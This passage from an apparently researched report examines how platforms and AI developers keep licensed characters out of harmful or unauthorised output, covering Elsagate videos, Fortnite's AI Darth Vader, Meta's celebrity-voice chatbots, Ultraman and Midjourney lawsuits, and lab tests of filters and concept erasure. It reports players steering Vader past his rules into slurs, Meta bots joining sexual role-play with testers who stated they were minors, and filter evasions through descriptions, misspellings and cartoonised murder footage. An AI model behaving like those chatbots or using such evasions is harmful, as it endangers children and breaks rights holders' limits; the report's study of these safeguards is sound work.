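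According to Engadget, YouTube began enforcing this rule in August. In November it added an age limit for such videos, which also kept them out of YouTube Kids, but the limit applied only after somebody had flagged the video. Videos took several days to move from the main site to the app, so viewers had some time to flag them.

The large figures YouTube published that month cover different things. *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube*, by Wright, the company's vice president of product management, gives the figures up to November 22. VICE News obtained those for the following week.

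| Action | Number | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Removed advertising, June to November 22 | 3.5 million videos | Family characters in violent or offensive scenes |
| Closed channels, week to November 22 | More than 50 | Content that might endanger a child |
| Removed videos, late November | More than 150,000 | Mostly innocent videos of real children that had drawn lewd comments |
| Removed advertising, late November | Nearly 2 million videos | Content posing as family-friendly |

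Readers are most likely to misread the figure of 150,000 removals, because YouTube took those videos down over comments viewers had written under them, according to the AFP report *Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children* (2017). When videos showed cartoon characters in inappropriate scenes, YouTube usually just removed their advertising. Advertisers were pausing their spending at the time, which may explain why YouTube dealt with advertising first.

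The age limit came almost eight months after the BBC report. Wright also said the company still found it hard to judge cartoons made for adults and videos of adults dressed as family characters, who might simply be at a comic convention.

### The Elsagate study

Two years later, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019), in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, measured how common these videos were and whether a program could detect them. They took search terms from a Reddit forum about the phenomenon, which its members called Elsagate after Elsa from *Frozen*. They added a random sample of videos, a list of popular ones and search terms for ordinary cartoons, then followed YouTube's recommendations for up to three steps, collecting about 845,000 recommended videos.

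Two of the researchers and one of 76 students then labelled each of about 5,000 videos. They labelled a video "disturbing" if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained things such as sexual hints, horror or children hitting each other, and "restricted" if it was unfit for under-17s and not aimed at small children. The other labels were "suitable" and "irrelevant" (harmless but of no interest to a toddler). After dropping the 4% of videos on which all three people disagreed, the team had 4,797, of which 929 were labelled disturbing.

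Agreement among the labellers was 0.60 on Fleiss's kappa, which is scaled like the alpha for the brand-safety companies. Agreement between the two researchers alone was 0.69. The companies agreed less, but they were sorting news articles into far more categories. A score of 0.60 is still low for a question as basic as whether a cartoon is fit for a toddler. Reviewers applying a studio's list would face finer questions and would need training that the students did not get.

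Blocking videos by title would have worked poorly. In the Elsagate group, 62.5% of videos with "Elsa" in the title were disturbing, as were 82.6% of those with "Spiderman". These shares are inflated because many of the videos came from a forum's list of suspects. Even so, blocking "Elsa" would have removed about three other videos, mostly harmless or irrelevant, for every five disturbing ones. Google's off-the-shelf image-recognition service did no better at detecting violence in ordinary cartoons. It marked some thumbnails as violent, but all of those videos were suitable. The ones the team inspected showed scenes like Tom hitting Jerry. Hitting is normal for Tom but would be alarming for Peppa Pig, so the context check needs to take the character into account.

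The team's classifier used each video's title, tags, thumbnail, viewing figures and details such as the length of the description, but not its frames or sound. It was 64% accurate with all four labels, and 84.3% accurate after the researchers merged them into "appropriate" and "inappropriate". Approving every video would have scored 71.9%, because most of the labelled videos were harmless.

The paper also reports 82% precision and 89% recall. These figures are consistent with the accuracy only if each is the average of separate figures for appropriate and inappropriate videos. In that case, the classifier caught nearly every inappropriate video in its test and wrongly flagged about 22% of the appropriate ones, which would make it a very strict filter.

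The classifier gave quite different results on the live site. The researchers simulated a toddler who picks one of the top ten search results and then follows ten random recommendations, repeating this 100 times for each search term. At least one flagged video appeared in 3.5% of the walks that began with Elsagate terms stripped of rude words, and in 1.3% of those that began with ordinary cartoon terms. Across all the walks, the classifier flagged only 338 videos and passed 176,619.

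Papadamou and colleagues checked these results by hand. Of the 338 flagged videos, 84.6% (about 286) were disturbing. Of a sample of 300 videos the classifier had passed, 1.6% (about five) were disturbing. Applied to all the videos it passed, that rate implies roughly 2,800 missed videos against 286 caught, a recall of about 9%. Because the estimate rests on only five videos, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%, but that is still far below 89%.

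The chance of meeting a disturbing video was therefore probably higher than 3.5%. If 1.6% of the videos were disturbing and they were evenly spread, about 15% of walks of ten videos would include one. The disturbing videos were probably clustered around certain characters, which would lower that figure. A real toddler also doesn't choose at random, and the team could collect videos only from YouTube's main site, not YouTube Kids.

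YouTube had been slow to deal with the disturbing videos. By May 2019, 20.5% of them were offline, but so were 9.65% of the suitable ones. Uploaders delete videos for their own reasons, so YouTube may have been responsible for only about half of the disturbing videos' disappearances. It had put an age limit on 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained. About 74% of all the disturbing videos were therefore still open to anyone, an average of two and a half years after upload. *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022) rechecked the channels in mid-2021 and found that about 5% of those that had posted disturbing videos had none left on the site.

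A video generator's developer can check both the request and the clip before anyone watches it, whereas YouTube had only a finished file with a deliberately deceptive title. But a person had to animate, or at least assemble, each of the 2017 videos, which limited their number.

### After generators made it cheap

That limit no longer exists. Android Authority summarises a Wired investigation into channels that post AI-made horror videos with a lot of bodily mutilation, using characters such as Minions and Thomas the Tank Engine. The characters and themes are almost the same as in 2017.

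A nastier variant starts from real footage. 404 Media's *‘Minion Gore’ Videos Use AI to Post Murder* describes people using Runway's video generator to make recordings of actual killings look like scenes from a Minions film. The clips drew thousands of views on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube before the platforms removed them. They seem to be harder for platforms to catch, probably because they no longer match the original recordings and look like cartoons to a classifier. The generator failed both to block characters it presumably had no licence for and to reject a video of a murder as input. The easier check was at upload to the generator, when the footage was still recognisable as a killing.

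Most AI-made children's videos don't use famous characters. In early 2026 the New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children (*How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, reprinted in The Star, 2026). Its reporters watched a popular children's channel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a CoComelon nursery-rhyme video, more than 40% of the clips appeared to contain AI-generated pictures. Typical clips showed a two-armed horse hatching from an egg, or elephants and flamingos doing gymnastics beside letters of the alphabet.

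The 40% figure comes from a single session, and the reporters identified AI-generated videos partly by eye and partly with an AI detector, so it is weak evidence about YouTube as a whole. Most of the clips show generic characters, such as a pink elephant, that no studio owns, so no studio could have objected to them under a licence. A filter that looked only for known characters would miss a lot of unsuitable material like this.

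Journalists again found the videos. The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples, and YouTube barred all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing on YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic-looking videos from the app. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI content but not animated AI videos for children, so parents and outside researchers have no simple way to count the animated ones.

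On April 1, 2026, more than 200 organisations and experts signed a letter asking YouTube and Google to act. *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (Tubefilter, 2026) reports that the children's advocacy group Fairplay organised the letter and that the American Federation of Teachers was among the 135 organisations that signed. According to Fortune (2026), the letter targets cheap, mass-produced clips designed to hold a child's attention, a broader complaint than the one about Peppa's teeth.

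*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) collects real videos from platforms and sorts the risks to children into six categories and 26 narrower labels. Its method reviews each video through several rounds of questions and draws on written expert knowledge, whereas the 2019 classifier judged each video once, from its packaging. The paper reports better recognition with both the broad and the narrow labels. The labels describe harm to children in general, not what suits a given character, though a developer could in principle replace the 26 labels with a studio's list.

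### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On May 16, 2025, Epic added a conversational Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their team and talk to him by voice or text. Google's Gemini generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had played the part for decades and died in 2024. Disney announced the feature with a statement of support from Jones's family. Disney said that it and Epic had developed the feature with a focus on consent and safety, to protect players and Disney's intellectual property.

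Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear within hours. In one clip he cursed back at a player, and in another he appeared to use an anti-gay slur, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) also lists remarks about pornography and about the criminal case against a well-known rapper. Epic had anticipated some of this. It had designed Vader not to flirt and had given players a way to report what he said.

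Epic told a reporter that it had changed the system within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Epic did not explain whether it counted from the first incident or from the first one it noticed. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* puts the announcement at 11:19 a.m. Eastern on launch day.

Epic made a second repair the same day. It explained that Vader had been answering a player's question about carcinogens and would no longer respond in that way. One anti-gay slur is also British slang for a cigarette, which might explain the exchange, though Epic's statement did not mention this. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* reports that players kept finding ways around Vader's rules and that Epic patched each failure in turn. Later failures are hard to trace because most of the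 coverage dates from the first few days. The small number of later reports could mean that the repairs held or that news outlets had lost interest.

Only the context check could fail in this case. Epic itself had put Vader in the game, so the system always knew whose rules applied, as Sora did when a user selected a friend's cameo. The rules he broke were also among the simplest a studio could write. No licensor wants its character to use slurs, and checking the text of each reply against a list of banned words would catch most of them. Such lists block far too much for news publishers, but Vader never needs those words. A ban on insults would be less simple, because he is supposed to be menacing.

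Live speech leaves less time for checking than video does. A five-second delay spoils a conversation, whereas someone who has asked for a video expects to wait and won't notice a few more seconds of filtering. But Vader's words existed as text before anyone heard them, so Epic could check them with far less computation than a developer needs to check several hundred frames. Epic also had only one character to monitor, while Disney's later Sora licence covered more than 200. That licence left out performers' voices, which removed this particular risk, though neither party seems to have linked the decision to Fortnite.

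The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a legal complaint against Epic and its subsidiary Llama Productions over the use of AI for the role of Darth Vader. The complaint concerned performers' work and would have arisen whatever the character said.

### Actors' voices in Meta AI

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can speak aloud on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. In September 2024 Meta gave it the voices of several celebrities, including Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and John Cena. Meta had signed deals worth millions of dollars and assured the actors that it would not use their voices in sexual contexts, according to NDTV's *Meta Allows Facebook, Instagram AI Chatbots To Have Sex Talks With Children*. Fortune (2025) says that the contracts restricted such use. Both rely on the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on April 26, 2025. The contracts aren't public.

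According to Information Age, the newspaper had learned that staff in several Meta departments had raised concerns about the chatbots. The newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months. Some posed as users as young as 13 and 14, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta’s celebrity chatbots under fire for inappropriate chats with minors* (2025). Bots with the licensed voices took part in sexual role-play with these testers, in several cases after acknowledging the age the tester had given.

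This was a serious failure of the context check. Meta knew whose voice it was because the user had chosen it from a menu. The rule was short, and the testers had stated the fact that should have ended the conversation.

The identity check failed too, because the bots took on characters that the actors had played, which the people who wrote the actors' contracts may not have foreseen. Kristen Bell voices Princess Anna in *Frozen*, and the bot with her voice became Anna in romantic role-play. Meta had paid for Bell's voice, but Anna belongs to Disney. A language model that has read about *Frozen* can play Anna without further help, and Bell's voice would make the result much closer to the film than a stranger's imitation.

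Disney told the Journal that it had never authorised Meta to put its characters in such scenarios and never would. It said it was very disturbed that minors might have had access to the material, and had demanded that Meta stop immediately. Disney had declined to comment on the YouTube cartoons eight years earlier. With Meta, it had a single company to address, which could change the product for every user.

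Meta called the newspaper's tests so manufactured that they were hypothetical. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days. Meta is probably right that few teenagers behave like a reporter who spends months trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. But the figure has the same weakness as Google's statement that YouTube is 99% brand safe. It includes responses to teenagers who wanted help with homework, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots refused those who tried to get sexual content. Meta also calculated the figure itself and, like DoubleVerify, could have missed its own errors.

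Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and sharply limited explicit conversations in the licensed voices. The Journal tested again, and the bot still often went along with romantic scenarios when a user claimed to be under age. This may be partly because the account limit depends on the age given at registration, while the testers stated theirs in the conversation. A month later, on May 27, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) cited the tests in a letter to Meta and noted that several of the available personas impersonated celebrities.

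The voices had been available for about seven months when the Journal published its report, compared with the half-hour that Epic reported for Vader's swearing. Much of the difference is probably because Fortnite players recorded Vader and posted the clips for fun, so Epic's staff could find the failures on social media. Conversations with Meta AI were private, and teenagers had good reason to keep quiet about them. Neither Disney nor the actors could have discovered the problem without their own testers.

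Context is also harder to check in a conversation than in a single clip. Each line of a role-play can look harmless, and a filter that judges one reply at a time will miss a fact that makes the scene forbidden if it came up twenty messages earlier. Video generators mostly avoid this problem if they make each clip from a fresh prompt, but not if they let a user revise the same clip over many requests.

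## Orders and demands to block characters: Ultraman, Midjourney and Seedance

Epic and Meta were embarrassed by voices they had permission to use. Companies that generate characters without permission face a blunter demand to stop producing them at all. Checking compliance only requires identifying the character, because a ban on Ultraman applies whatever he is doing. Chinese courts have ruled on such demands, an American court is hearing one, and ByteDance received others over Seedance 2.0. These disputes also raise the question of how many failures a developer is allowed, which any character licence has to settle.

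### A keyword filter in Guangzhou

Ultraman is a giant hero from Japanese television. Tsuburaya Productions, which owns the character, gave a Shanghai company the exclusive licence for China. In late December 2023 the licensee found that a website called Tab in the case generated images of Ultraman on request. The licensee sued, and the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on February 8, 2024, little more than a month after the filing, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

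KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that the prompt "Ultraman" produced a picture identical to an existing one. Prompts for Ultraman with long hair or in a cartoon style produced variations on that picture. The court found that the website had copied the character and made unauthorised adaptations of him.

The website's operator argued that China's rules for generative AI services did not cover it because it had not trained the model. It only sent users' prompts to another company's program and displayed the results. The court disagreed, but it refused to order the operator to delete Ultraman from the training data because the operator had done no training. That left filtering as the main way to stop the Ultraman pictures.

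The operator had already begun to block some keywords, but at trial other words connected with Ultraman still produced a very similar picture. The court told the operator to go further, until the website no longer produced substantially similar pictures in response to "any Ultraman-related prompts", in KWM's wording.

This order depends on what the user asks for, so it doesn't require a model that is incapable of drawing Ultraman. It plainly covers prompts that contain his name, and presumably those that name a particular version, such as Ultraman Tiga. It is less clear whether it covers "a silver giant with glowing eyes and a light on his chest". If related prompts are only those an ordinary user would type to get Ultraman, a thorough list of names and nicknames might nearly satisfy the court, but no list of words would be enough if they include anything a determined user might type with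 Ultraman in mind. The narrower reading fits better with the rest of the judgment, in which the court warned against overburdening AI providers and spoke of care that is "reasonable and affordable".

The licensee had asked for RMB 300,000 and received RMB 10,000, about $1,400. In deciding that the operator was at fault, the court listed three omissions:

- The website had no way for copyright owners to complain.
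- Its terms did not remind users to respect other people's rights.
- It did not mark its pictures as AI-generated.

None of these concerns how well the filter worked. The court judged the operator's past conduct by its procedures and its future conduct by the images generated.

### Models that users train

Later Chinese cases involved platforms where users upload pictures of a character to train a LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) model, a small add-on that lets an existing image generator draw a new subject. Other users can then use the add-on with their own prompts.

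The Hangzhou Internet Court held one of these platforms liable for helping its users infringe the Ultraman copyright. It ordered the platform to stop and to pay RMB 30,000, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025). A higher court upheld the decision in December 2024. Song and Wang call it the first Chinese case to find an AI platform indirectly liable, on the ground that the platform knew or should have known what its users were doing.

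The court had several reasons to expect more of this platform than of a company that merely publishes a model. The National Law Review explains that the platform collected membership fees and rewarded users for publishing their models. It also displayed Ultraman pictures among its homepage recommendations, so it could hardly have been unaware of them. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, adds that the court gave weight to how reliably the add-ons produced Ultraman, compared with ordinary AI generation. A licensed generator would also be reliable, because a studio's customers would expect Mickey Mouse to look right every time.

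A Shanghai court reached the opposite result on November 3, 2025, in a case about Medusa, a character from the Chinese fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*. It held the user who had made the Medusa model liable but cleared the platform. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the platform had a complaint mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement, and nothing showed that it was at fault. The complaint mechanism and the clauses are two of the three things that the Guangzhou operator lacked. The platform didn't have to show that its service could no longer draw Medusa.

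According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), Chinese platforms need not screen pictures and prompts in advance when users supply both, because such a duty would be too heavy and would hold back the industry. Platforms can still be liable if they fail to take reasonable care over infringement they know or have reason to know about. The work's fame matters here because an ordinary platform can spot Ultraman more easily than an obscure character.

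The Guangzhou order is hard to enforce without checking prompts, so the two positions may look inconsistent, but the difference is probably where the character came from. Tab's users typed a name and the service supplied Ultraman, whereas in Hangzhou and Shanghai someone had first trained the model on the character's appearance. The Guangzhou order also covered only one character, and blocking one character takes much less work than screening every prompt for every possible infringement.

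### The studios' argument against Midjourney

Midjourney is an American company whose subscribers generate images, and since 2025 videos, from prompts. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September, citing examples that included Batman and *Rick and Morty*. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) includes many examples with very simple prompts, such as a picture of Yoda that a Reddit user posted with its prompt, "yoda".

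The studios argue that Midjourney could block their characters because it already blocks other material. A user who asks for nudity or violence gets a message that the "AI Moderator" is unsure about the prompt. The company also bans hate speech and disrespectful images of public figures. The studios want similar checks that would reject prompts asking for their characters and screen finished pictures for them. They say competing services already do this. Disney and Universal each sent Midjourney a letter before suing, and Midjourney admits that it did not respond before the suit.

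Midjourney maintains that its users are the ones infringing. Even if they are, the studios can still hold the company liable if it could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it. Its working nudity filter is evidence of that control. The studios also claim that the infringement was wilful, partly because Midjourney still had no character filter after two letters. A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum damages to $150,000 per work.

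The studios' complaint also explains why a ban on unlicensed characters matters to licence limits. Companies that license Disney's characters have to follow the restrictions in their contracts, while Midjourney avoids those restrictions because it has no contract. If OpenAI had refused to let Mickey drink whisky in Sora, a user could have tried Midjourney instead. A studio's brand appendix is therefore unlikely to achieve much if an unlicensed generator will draw the same scene.

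### Midjourney's reply

Midjourney admits that it filters nudity and some violence but has no measures specific to the studios' works, and it denies that it needs any. In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) argues that it "cannot know" whether a picture infringes copyright unless the owner gives notice and it learns how somebody is using the picture. A user might be making non-commercial fan art, trying out an idea or criticising a film. Midjourney says the studios should have used its takedown procedure, in which the owner identifies particular pictures and their web addresses, and the accused user can respond.

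As with pictures of characters, a violent picture alone doesn't settle whether its use is lawful. Most violent pictures are legal, yet Midjourney blocks some of them without asking what they are for. Midjourney admits in its refusal message that the moderation might have "gotten confused", so it already accepts some wrongful refusals for the sake of a cleaner service. Ashurst, another law firm, is also unpersuaded by the appeal to experimentation. In its view, only the studios may sell pictures of their characters or license others to do so, including a picture of Shrek folding his arms.

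Midjourney has a better point about duty, since a company that chooses to ban nudity isn't thereby obliged to ban Shrek. Refusing every picture of Shrek would also block fan art and criticism that the law might allow, much as Sora's October blocks stopped Dracula. A licensed developer avoids this difficulty because its contract lists the characters, and it doesn't need to decide whether a user's clip is fair use.

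Blocking characters is also harder than the studios' comparison with nudity suggests. Nudity is one subject that hardly changes, while the studios own thousands of characters and release new ones every year. Midjourney could easily add "Yoda" to a prompt filter, which would stop the Reddit user's request, but the list attached to the complaint is only representative, so Midjourney would have to identify the other characters itself. The competitors' filters are also less complete than the complaint suggests, since the Sony tests described earlier found that they depended heavily on names.

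Takedown notices would not solve the studios' problem either. Like fingerprints, they deal with one picture at a time and don't stop the next user from generating another.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law protecting websites from liability for users' posts covers a company that creates the picture itself. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) quotes one who says that Midjourney, unlike YouTube, created the work. Another points out that users may alter a picture before using it, so a court might have to consider each picture separately.

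The same article explains why a filter might help Midjourney in court. In 1984 the US Supreme Court cleared Sony over its video recorder because the device had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had promoted its service as a way to copy films. One lawyer quoted in the article thinks filters would move Midjourney closer to Sony's position, but that the company doesn't want them because users like recognisable characters. The studios have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". Because of that advertising, MiniMax looks more like Grokster than Midjourney does.

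The idea that filters count in a developer's favour already has some support. Ashurst contrasts Midjourney's position with a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic over its Claude models, in which the court took Anthropic's output filters into account.

### The cases at the end of 2026

The court has combined the Disney, Universal and Warner suits but does not appear to have decided whether Midjourney must filter characters. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* (2025) reports that both sides proposed timetables running well into 2027, with a trial of about 14 days.

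In 2026 the parties mostly fought over evidence. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covered AI used for pictures and videos that reach consumers. Сизов (2026), in *Midjourney*, reports that the company also wanted the order to cover internal work such as storyboards, because that work might show that the studios also train AI on other people's material. The studios' lead lawyer called the request a fishing expedition and said that the studios did not want to close Midjourney down, only to stop it copying their films and shows.

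On September 29 the magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) says the transfer includes captions, and that a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out. The captions should show how often the training data paired a picture with a name such as "Darth Vader". That could help the studios argue that Midjourney knew which characters its models were learning to draw, and that it could have excluded them.

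Midjourney also asked the court in July to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision involving the internet provider Cox, which limited when a provider is liable for what its customers do. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not ruled by mid-October. If Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still argue that it infringed directly, and that it controlled and profited from its users' infringement. The existing nudity filter is most useful to the studios in that last argument, so it would still be relevant.

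### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Disney and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent letters of protest, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The dispute led to a memorandum dated August 17, 2026. ByteDance has not published the details of its guardrails, so outsiders can't tell which characters they cover or whether they check the prompt, the finished clip or both.

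Seedance is harder to filter than the Guangzhou website because users can upload a picture of a character instead of naming it. ByteDance would have to compare such uploads with pictures of protected characters, or check the generated clip.

A promise of stronger safeguards is also hard to hold anyone to, because even a filter that blocks only the prompt "Spider-Man" is stronger than no filter. A useful test would run the same requests before and after the change, including some that name a character, some that only describe one and some that rely on an uploaded picture. It would also include harmless requests for original superheroes in red and blue, because a tighter filter might refuse those too.

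### What counts as enough

The parties to these disputes use at least four standards. Suppose two services receive complaints about Ultraman. Both have a complaint form, warn users in their terms and remove reported pictures within a day. Service A also filters prompts, blocking 99.9% of those that name him but only 70% of those that describe him without the name. Service B has no filter.

| Standard | Closest example | Service A | Service B |
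|---|---|---|---|
| No infringing picture, whatever the prompt | Part of the order the studios want against Midjourney | Fails | Fails |
| No similar picture from prompts related to the character | The Guangzhou order | Passes or fails depending on what "related" means | Fails |
| Reasonable care | The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings | Probably passes | Passes if a court follows Shanghai, and may fail if it follows Hangzhou |
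| Removal after notice | Midjourney's position | Passes | Passes |

Service A lets through one named prompt in 1,000, which is a problem even on the narrow reading of the Guangzhou order. A strict court would call that a breach, but one that heeded its own warning about overburdening providers might tolerate it, at least if the operator fixed the gap quickly.

The studios ask for two of these standards. They want the court to forbid Midjourney from infringing their copyrights, which allows no failures, and from offering its service without "appropriate copyright protection measures". A good filter that sometimes fails can satisfy the second request, but the first requires a filter that never fails or removing the characters from the model.

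No statistical filter is likely to meet a standard of zero failures on a busy service. If users make 10,000 attempts a day to generate a banned character, a filter that misses one in 100,000 will still let through about 37 pictures a year. To have a 95% chance of a year without a failure, it could miss no more than about one in 71 million. Nobody could realistically verify such a low rate in advance, because doing so with 95% confidence would take more than 200 million test prompts without a miss.

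A fixed test is much easier to run. The owner and the developer could agree on 2,000 ordinary prompts and require that none produces the character. But a clean result would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.15%. At 10,000 attempts a day, a filter that passed could still let through up to 15 pictures a day. The result also depends on who writes the prompts, because Service A would do well on a list of names and badly on a list of descriptions.

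Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot* reports that earlier image generators returned recognisable characters for neutral prompts that named none, such as "outer space bounty hunter" and "animated toys". A standard limited to prompts that name the character would miss these pictures, although they are as much of a problem for the owner as pictures made by naming it.

Courts have to choose among these standards after the event, but a studio and a developer can write their choice into the licence. Disney and OpenAI's announcement mentioned only "reasonable controls", which is closest to the standard of reasonable care. Disney might have accepted that for ordinary brand rules but wanted a standard closer to zero failures for sexual or racist scenes. None of the four standards limits how many harmless requests the developer may refuse. Service A could meet the strictest one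 by refusing every prompt that involves a giant or a robot, and its users would have no say. A developer negotiating a licence should therefore also ask for a cap on wrongful refusals, measured on a fixed set of harmless prompts. Otherwise the studio will have little reason to care how many there are.

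## Laboratory tests of character blocking

Since 2024, researchers have tested character blocking with fixed sets of prompts, much like the set a studio and a developer might agree on for a licence. Most of these tests use still images and measure whether a control can keep a character out altogether, which is closer to what the studios demanded of Midjourney than to enforcing a licence limit. They are still useful because the researchers know what each prompt should or shouldn't produce and can count failures that no user would report.

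### Characters without their names

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five image models and an early video model, VideoFusion, could generate 50 popular characters from films, animation and video games, including Batman, Elsa, Mario and Pikachu. The researchers used GPT-4V, a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures as well as text), to judge whether each result was recognisable as the character.

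Their most detailed results are for Playground v2.5, an open image model. It drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt gave the name, and about 24 when the prompt was a 60-word description that left the name out. Even a perfect name filter would therefore have left users able to generate most of the characters. Five well-chosen keywords did nearly as well as the 60-word descriptions, and 20 keywords did better. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

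The most effective keywords were those that appear most often beside a character's name in LAION, a very large public collection of captioned web images. The model probably learned the association from captions, so it may generate Mario when a user only wants a plumber. The team also ranked 100 descriptions of each character by how closely the model's text encoder associated them with the name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16.

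These models mostly failed to draw a character if its name was even slightly misspelled in the prompt. A year later, Sora generated *Animal Crossing* when prompted with "crossing aminal". As generators get better at handling imperfect requests, a list of blocked names must cover more variants.

Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen image generators in March 2026. The three that anyone can download refused no prompts, Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1%, and Amazon's Titan refused about 50%. Most of the fourteen still produced recognisable intellectual property for 30% to 45% of the prompts. More popular subjects appeared in the output 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, but the generators refused them only 1.2 times as often. A studio's most famous characters are therefore probably the ones that get past the refusals most often.

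### Changing the request

A developer can use prompt rewriting instead of refusing a request. A language model replaces the user's text with a safer version before the generator receives it. OpenAI used this method for its image generator DALL·E 3, and He and colleagues imitated it with the same instructions. For the prompt "Mario", the rewriter removed the name but still described the character, as a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

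A negative prompt is a second text that lists what the picture should not contain. At each denoising step, the generator makes one noise prediction for the user's prompt (P) and another for the negative prompt (N), then combines them:

guided prediction = N + w × (P − N)

The number w sets how strongly the generator moves towards P and away from N. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VideoEraser* that if the user asks for exactly what the negative prompt forbids, P and N are almost the same, so the difference between them is close to zero and the result stays near N. This may be why negative prompts did little on their own when the user's prompt named the character.

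| Control on Playground v2.5 | Characters recognised, out of 50 | Match with the general request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt "copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewriting | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewriting and the negative prompt with name and keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

The last column is the probability that another model gives to "yes" when asked whether the picture shows, for instance, a cartoon mouse. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts worked much better together, probably because rewriting removes the direct request and the negative prompt then suppresses the character's remaining features. Rewriting failed more often when the new text kept more of the keywords that identify the character. A general instruction to avoid copyrighted characters had no effect.

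GPT-4V judged 82.5% of pictures correctly. The fall from 30 characters to 4 is much too large to be explained by judging errors, but the remaining four could be mostly false alarms, or the true number could be higher. The same combination cut the count on VideoFusion only from 28.3 to 11.3, compared with final counts of 1.7 to 4.7 on the four open image models. VideoFusion is an old model, so its results may not apply to current video generators.

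The developer has to work out which character the user wants before naming it in a negative prompt. He et al. assumed that the developer could do this and sketched two ways to do it. When the user describes a character without naming it, this is the same task as the identity check.

For a licensed character, the developer would want to keep the character and rewrite the scene, so that a request for the cartoon mouse drinking whisky produces the mouse drinking lemonade. This seems easy to build, and the user would still get a clip, though some users would be annoyed by a scene they hadn't asked for. But He and colleagues tested only changes to the character.

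Rewriting the text is not enough when a user also uploads a picture. *ConceptGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard against sexual, violent and illegal content for video generators that take both. Without a safeguard, 90% of the test requests produced harmful videos. Editing only the uploaded picture reduced this to 62%, and also suppressing the harmful meaning in the text reduced it to 10%. A developer would presumably have to cover both inputs for characters too, since a drawing of the mouse and the text "this figure drinks whisky" each look harmless alone.

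### Removing a character from the model

Concept erasure changes the model so that it stops producing a subject even when asked. *CleanVideo* (2026) defines the goal with two conditions:

1. For a prompt that contains the target, the altered model should predict what the original model would have predicted for a neutral substitute.
2. For every other prompt, the altered model should predict what the original did.

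To erase Batman, a developer might choose "a man in a dark coat" as the substitute. Some methods retrain part of the model over many small steps, while others directly calculate new weights for the layers that connect the text to the picture. *GrOCE* (2025) shows examples of erasing Batman, Minions and Snoopy from image models.

A model can still draw an erased character from a description. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Superman, who may still appear when a prompt combines a man, blue tights and a red cape. *Unlearn in Context* (2026), which includes Mario among its targets, attributes part of the problem to training on the bare name, which represents the target imprecisely. Its method instead trains on the name in varied contexts.

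Stronger erasure damages related subjects. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested thirteen erasure methods on an image model, with targets such as horses, dogs and castles. With STEREO, the most thorough method, the target came back in only 3.5% of tests with indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack. But STEREO scored only 18 out of 100 for preserving related subjects such as donkeys. A gentler method, SEOT, scored 85, but the target came back in 24.5% of the indirect tests. None of the thirteen methods did well at both removing the target and preserving related subjects.

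The team also proved a lower limit on the damage, which holds under two assumptions about how the model's internal activity affects its pictures:

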